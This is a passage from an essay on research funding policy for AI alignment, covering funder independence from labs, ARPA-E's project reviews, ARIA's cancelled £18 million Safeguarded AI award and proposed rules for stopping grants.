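Any of these methods can go wrong if the people choosing depend on the people applying. Frontier labs help fund the Alignment Project and helped set AI Forge's challenges. One philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, has backed Resolution, Redwood Research, FAR.AI and MATS, so it supplies much of the money that doesn't come from governments or labs.

None of this proves that anyone has steered the money badly. OpenAI's contribution equalled about a fifth of what the Alignment Project awarded, but reviewers had already approved the projects it paid for, so OpenAI had little say over them. A government institute that tests frontier models also depends on the labs for early access. That dependence probably gives the labs more influence than their donations do, because an official who annoys a lab may lose the access.

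Dependence on one philanthropy can also narrow the range of research that gets proposed. Coefficient Giving may have excellent judgement, but researchers who need its money learn what it likes and write proposals to match. A direction that its staff find unconvincing may get no proposals at all. The £80 million funder could do some good just by occasionally disagreeing with Coefficient Giving.

Keeping everyone with an interest away from the decisions would exclude most of the people who understand the work. The sociologist Peter Evans faced a similar problem when he compared how Brazil, India and South Korea built computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. He found that the most effective officials had what he called "embedded autonomy". They talked to companies constantly and knew what those companies could do, but they had won their jobs in competitive exams, expected long careers in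 the ministry and could refuse what the companies asked for.

Officials need both independence and close ties to business. Indian officials were fairly independent but kept business at a distance, so they often didn't know what firms needed. Officials with close ties but no independence end up serving the firms' interests.

Alignment funders are already well embedded, since many of their staff have worked at labs or expect to. Autonomy is harder to come by. Korean officials could withhold cheap loans from a company that performed badly, and an £80 million fund has nothing comparable to withhold from a frontier lab. Its independence has to come from needing the labs as little as possible, and from rules such as these:

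- Labs and donors can describe problems to the funder, but they don't score proposals or see the ranking.
- Money from a lab goes into the general pot, or to projects that reviewers have already approved.
- Nobody reviews a round in which they, their employer or a recent co-author has applied. In a field this small, that means recruiting reviewers from cryptography, statistics and other neighbouring subjects.
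- Programme staff serve fixed terms and wait a year before joining an organisation they have funded.
- The funder publishes each reviewer's name after the round, along with its reasons whenever it overrules the scores.

A funder can check whether the rules are working by reviewing its funding decisions. If after two years it has neither turned down a topic that a lab wanted nor paid for research that a lab would have preferred not to see, it probably isn't independent.

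### Would public money fill the field with useless work?

Some alignment researchers think public funding on a large scale would be worse than none. The argument, which has had a long airing on the field's forums, goes roughly as follows:

1. Politicians can't judge alignment research, so they will rely on whoever looks like an expert.
2. A lot of money will attract a lot of people, many with projects that mention alignment but don't help with the hard part of it.
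3. A field's standards depend on its typical members more than on its best ones. Once the newcomers are a majority, they will review the grants, train the students and decide what counts as success.
4. Cancer research can survive this, because clinical trials eventually show which ideas work. Alignment has no such test, so nothing would push the bad work out.

Good researchers would have trouble finding each other, and newcomers would mostly learn from the wrong people. People who make this argument also worry that much of the extra work would make AI more capable.

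One reply is that wasteful systems still get a lot done. A few hundred perfectly organised amateurs would have discovered far less about cancer than researchers have in today's huge, inefficient system. Another reply is that private funders may be no better, since they also judge many proposals on superficial signs. France publicly funds an unusually large number of permanent posts in mathematics and has won almost as many Fields Medals as the United States. Machine learning is an enormous field that relies heavily on public money, and it keeps advancing.

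The last two examples are weaker than they look because mathematicians can check a proof and machine learning researchers can see whether a model scores better. Alignment researchers can check only parts of their work this way. If the argument is right, new money will go to exactly those parts and not to the most dangerous problems.

The fourth step is therefore the strongest, but it applies equally to private money. The OpenAI Foundation could cause the same trouble if it spent a large share of its $25 billion quickly. The risk depends on how fast the field grows compared with its supply of people who can tell good work from bad, and by that measure £27 million a year is a modest risk. The argument gives funders good reason to expand in steps and spend part of the money on hidden tests, but little reason to spend nothing.

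### How ARPA-E changes and ends projects

Choosing well matters less if a funder can correct its mistakes. ARPA-E probably has the best records of a public agency trying to do this. Since 2009 it has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. Those projects produced at least 173 companies, which have raised $15.2 billion from private investors, though some would surely have found backers without the agency.

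Each project team agrees milestones with its programme director and meets the director every quarter. The director then rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed important ones and may not recover. In the 440 completed projects that the National Academies studied, directors rated 55% of quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red. They added or deleted milestones in at least 45% of projects. On average, they also extended projects by half a year and added $200,000 to an initial award of about $2.3 million.

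The directors ended only 25 of the 440 projects early, or about 6%, so ARPA-E's reputation for toughness rests mostly on changing projects rather than ending them. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that directors reacted more strongly to bad performance than to good. Projects that had their time or budget cut were less likely to produce papers or other early results. This could be because the directors had spotted weak projects or because the cuts had damaged sound ones.

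ARPA-E has no rule that ends a project automatically, and its ratings suggest that such a rule would stop some projects that could recover. About 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter, which can happen because a project's leader is ill. A red project had a 34% chance of improving by the next quarter. A rule that ended every project after two red quarters in a row would have stopped roughly 25% of projects, four times as many as the directors stopped, and some of those later recovered and finished.

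Directors who decide whether to continue projects may be too attached to the ones they chose. But about 70% of projects changed director at least once, and the National Academies found no sign that this did any harm. A funder can therefore let someone new make the decision with little harm.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARPA-E mostly ends projects that miss their milestones. ARIA, the British agency, cancelled a project before it began because the agency expected others to do the work.

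The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in 2024 and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to keep a powerful AI system inside a secure facility and use it to help build narrower systems, such as one that runs part of a power grid. Each narrower system would have a mathematical guarantee that it was safe for its purpose. One group of teams would build the mathematical tools, and another would try them out in industry. The machine learning part of the programme would adapt frontier AI to use the tools.

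ARIA wanted a single organisation to do all the machine learning. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. The full call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ran from 25 June to 1 October and offered one award of £18 million, almost a third of the programme's money. The winner had to be a British nonprofit with excellent security and an independent board, and had to find another £3.6 million elsewhere. Applications could run to 50 pages, up to 40 of them on how the organisation would work.

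ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on 28 November, programme director David Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would probably "come online soon by default". Close to the application deadline, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop. Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that they could, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

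ARIA then dropped a planned second round of industrial applications and moved the main focus of its applications work to cybersecurity, according to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*. It let existing projects finish and left the toolmakers' contracts unchanged. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), she wrote that the £18 million had moved to the tools, which should let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove that it is correct. Her second reason for the new direction was that timely international agreement to use powerful AI only behind safeguards like these, which the programme's staff had originally hoped to encourage, now looked less likely.

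ARIA deserves credit for stopping. It applied the additionality test to its largest award, accepted the result and acted before it had spent the £18 million. Many agencies would have funded the best applicant anyway. But this was also about the easiest time to stop, because no organisation yet had staff or a building that depended on the money. The decision is weak evidence that ARIA could end a project two years in.

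The first choice was weaker. Nobody could be sure in early 2024 how fast frontier AI would improve, so the original idea was a reasonable gamble. By June 2025, though, some of the surprising models were already out, and the call itself told applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could do and to predict how general AI progress would change the results. ARIA had therefore seen the right question, but left it to applicants instead of answering it before opening the call. Teams then spent a summer on proposals, and some had presumably found outside donors, for an award that was never made. The timetable was also a poor fit, because the winner would have had two years to found an institution, secure it, hire staff and do the research while AI models changed every few months.

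ARIA was right to stop, but it also made an avoidable mistake, which lay more in opening the June call than in making the original bet. It had no rule for this situation. The decision to stop came from a chance remark, and a less candid director might not have made it.

The new plan faces the same test. If AI models improve at writing proofs as fast as they have at writing software, companies may build similar tools without ARIA. Dalrymple hopes that labs will train their models on the toolkit. That would make the tools more useful, but it would also show that the labs want something like them. The plan's aim has also moved far enough to matter to a funder interested mainly in alignment. Secure software limits what a misaligned or malicious AI system can break, but it doesn't improve the system's goals.

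ARIA has at least made later changes easier. Its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a cybersecurity call with no fixed deadline. Staff review applications every quarter, teams work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA may make no awards in a given quarter or close the call early. This limits how much the agency can lose from any one wrong decision. But applicants carry more of the risk, and a university that needs a year to hire a researcher may not find the terms attractive.

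### The cost of stopping too early

Frequent reviews suit software but can harm slow research. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) studied 103,164 rounds of NIH funding to see which grants the agency renewed. It measured risk in four ways, including how extreme a grant's results were and how far the scientist had moved from earlier work. On every measure, the riskiest tenth of grants won renewal less often than the safest tenth, by 4 to 11 percentage points. The typical renewal rate was around 45%.

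Some of this caution may be right, since many risky projects fail. But when the NIH did renew risky grants, patents cited the resulting papers more often than papers from safe grants, which suggests that the NIH was rejecting too many risky projects. The penalty for risk was also larger for newcomers and in newer areas of research, both of which are common in alignment. Unlike in Boudreau's experiment, novelty by itself did not count against applicants, perhaps because reviewers at renewal already had results to look at.

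One rule can't suit every project. For example, suppose a project costs £2 million, including £500,000 in the first year, and has a 10% chance of success. After a year, it has nothing to show. Suppose the same is true of 90% of projects that will eventually fail. Among those that will eventually succeed, suppose it is true of 10% of experimental projects and 70% of theoretical ones.

| | Experiment | Theory |
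|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at the start | 10% | 10% |
| Chance after a year with no results | 1% | 8% |
| Value of success needed to justify starting | £20 million | £20 million |
| Value of success needed to justify the remaining £1.5 million | £123 million | £19 million |

The funder should nearly always stop the experiment. The theory project is, if anything, slightly better value than at the start, because its chance of success has hardly fallen and a quarter of its cost is already paid. The percentages are invented, but the comparison holds in any field where good projects usually start slowly.

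Repeated reviews add to the danger of ending slow projects that would have succeeded. If each review wrongly ends 10% of those that remain, five reviews end 41% in total.

### A scheme for the £80 million funder

The funder can reduce this risk by separating two checks that most agencies combine. The first is whether outside developments have made the project unnecessary, as happened at ARIA. Frontier AI changes fast enough that the funder should check this every six months, but it doesn't need a report from the researchers to do so. A staff member can give the project's next task to the best available AI model and ask people at the labs what they are working on. The second check is whether the research is going well, and its timing should depend on how soon good work in that direction normally produces visible results.

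For a £2 million grant, the funder could pay £500,000 up front and release the rest after the first full review. Resolution's grant also holds money back, but releases it according to hiring and computing needs rather than findings. The funder and researchers should write the conditions into the contract before anyone spends anything, while they can still discuss failure calmly.

| Project | First full review | End or redirect it if |
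|---|---|---|
| Training AI to do a specific task | 6 months | a model anyone can buy does the task about as well |
| Interpretability tool | 12 months | it finds planted flaws no more often than existing tools do |
| Scalable oversight method | 12 months | judges who use it are no more accurate on hard questions than judges who don't |
| Learning theory | 18 months | it has no proof, definition or prediction that outside mathematicians think others could use |
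| Shared dataset or software | 12 months | fewer than three outside teams have used it |

A project that meets its stop rule should end unless someone who didn't choose it writes down a reason to continue and a new date. For example, that person might extend a project on debate between models if a much stronger model is due in three months. Staff on a project that ends should get about six months' pay, because people who fear sudden unemployment will choose low-risk work and hide bad news.

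The funder could have a panel reject the weakest half of proposals, then group the rest by the assumption each depends on. Within each group, the funder could support any proposal that at least one reviewer strongly favors, and draw lots if there are too many. A few million pounds could go through regrantors, separate from the £6 million for individual researchers. Using several methods at once would also let the funder compare them, which hardly any agency has done.

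It should also reserve about £8 million for directions that nobody has proposed yet, and add to that reserve any money saved from projects that end early. Without a reserve, staff can fund a new idea only by taking money from an old one, so they will tend to keep funding the old one.

To judge results, the funder needs several measures, because each one misleads in its own way.

| Measure | Main fault |
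|---|---|
| Citations | Slow to recognise unusual work, and easy to raise by joining a popular topic |
| Use by other research groups | Favours tools over theory |
| Adoption by frontier labs | Favours methods that improve products |
| Success in hidden tests | Planted flaws may differ from natural ones |
| Newcomers still in the field after two years | Counts people without showing whether their work is any good |

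NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016) summarizes good evidence from Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan that counting citations over a short period can miss the value of novel papers. Three years is a short period, so a low citation count by then shouldn't lead the funder to end a theory project.

The funder will still stop some projects that would have worked, and normally it would never find out. It could learn a little by randomly choosing one or two projects that fail a review and funding them to the end. This is expensive at £1.5 million each, and two projects can't prove much. But if several funders did the same and pooled their results, they would begin to learn how often they stop projects too soon.
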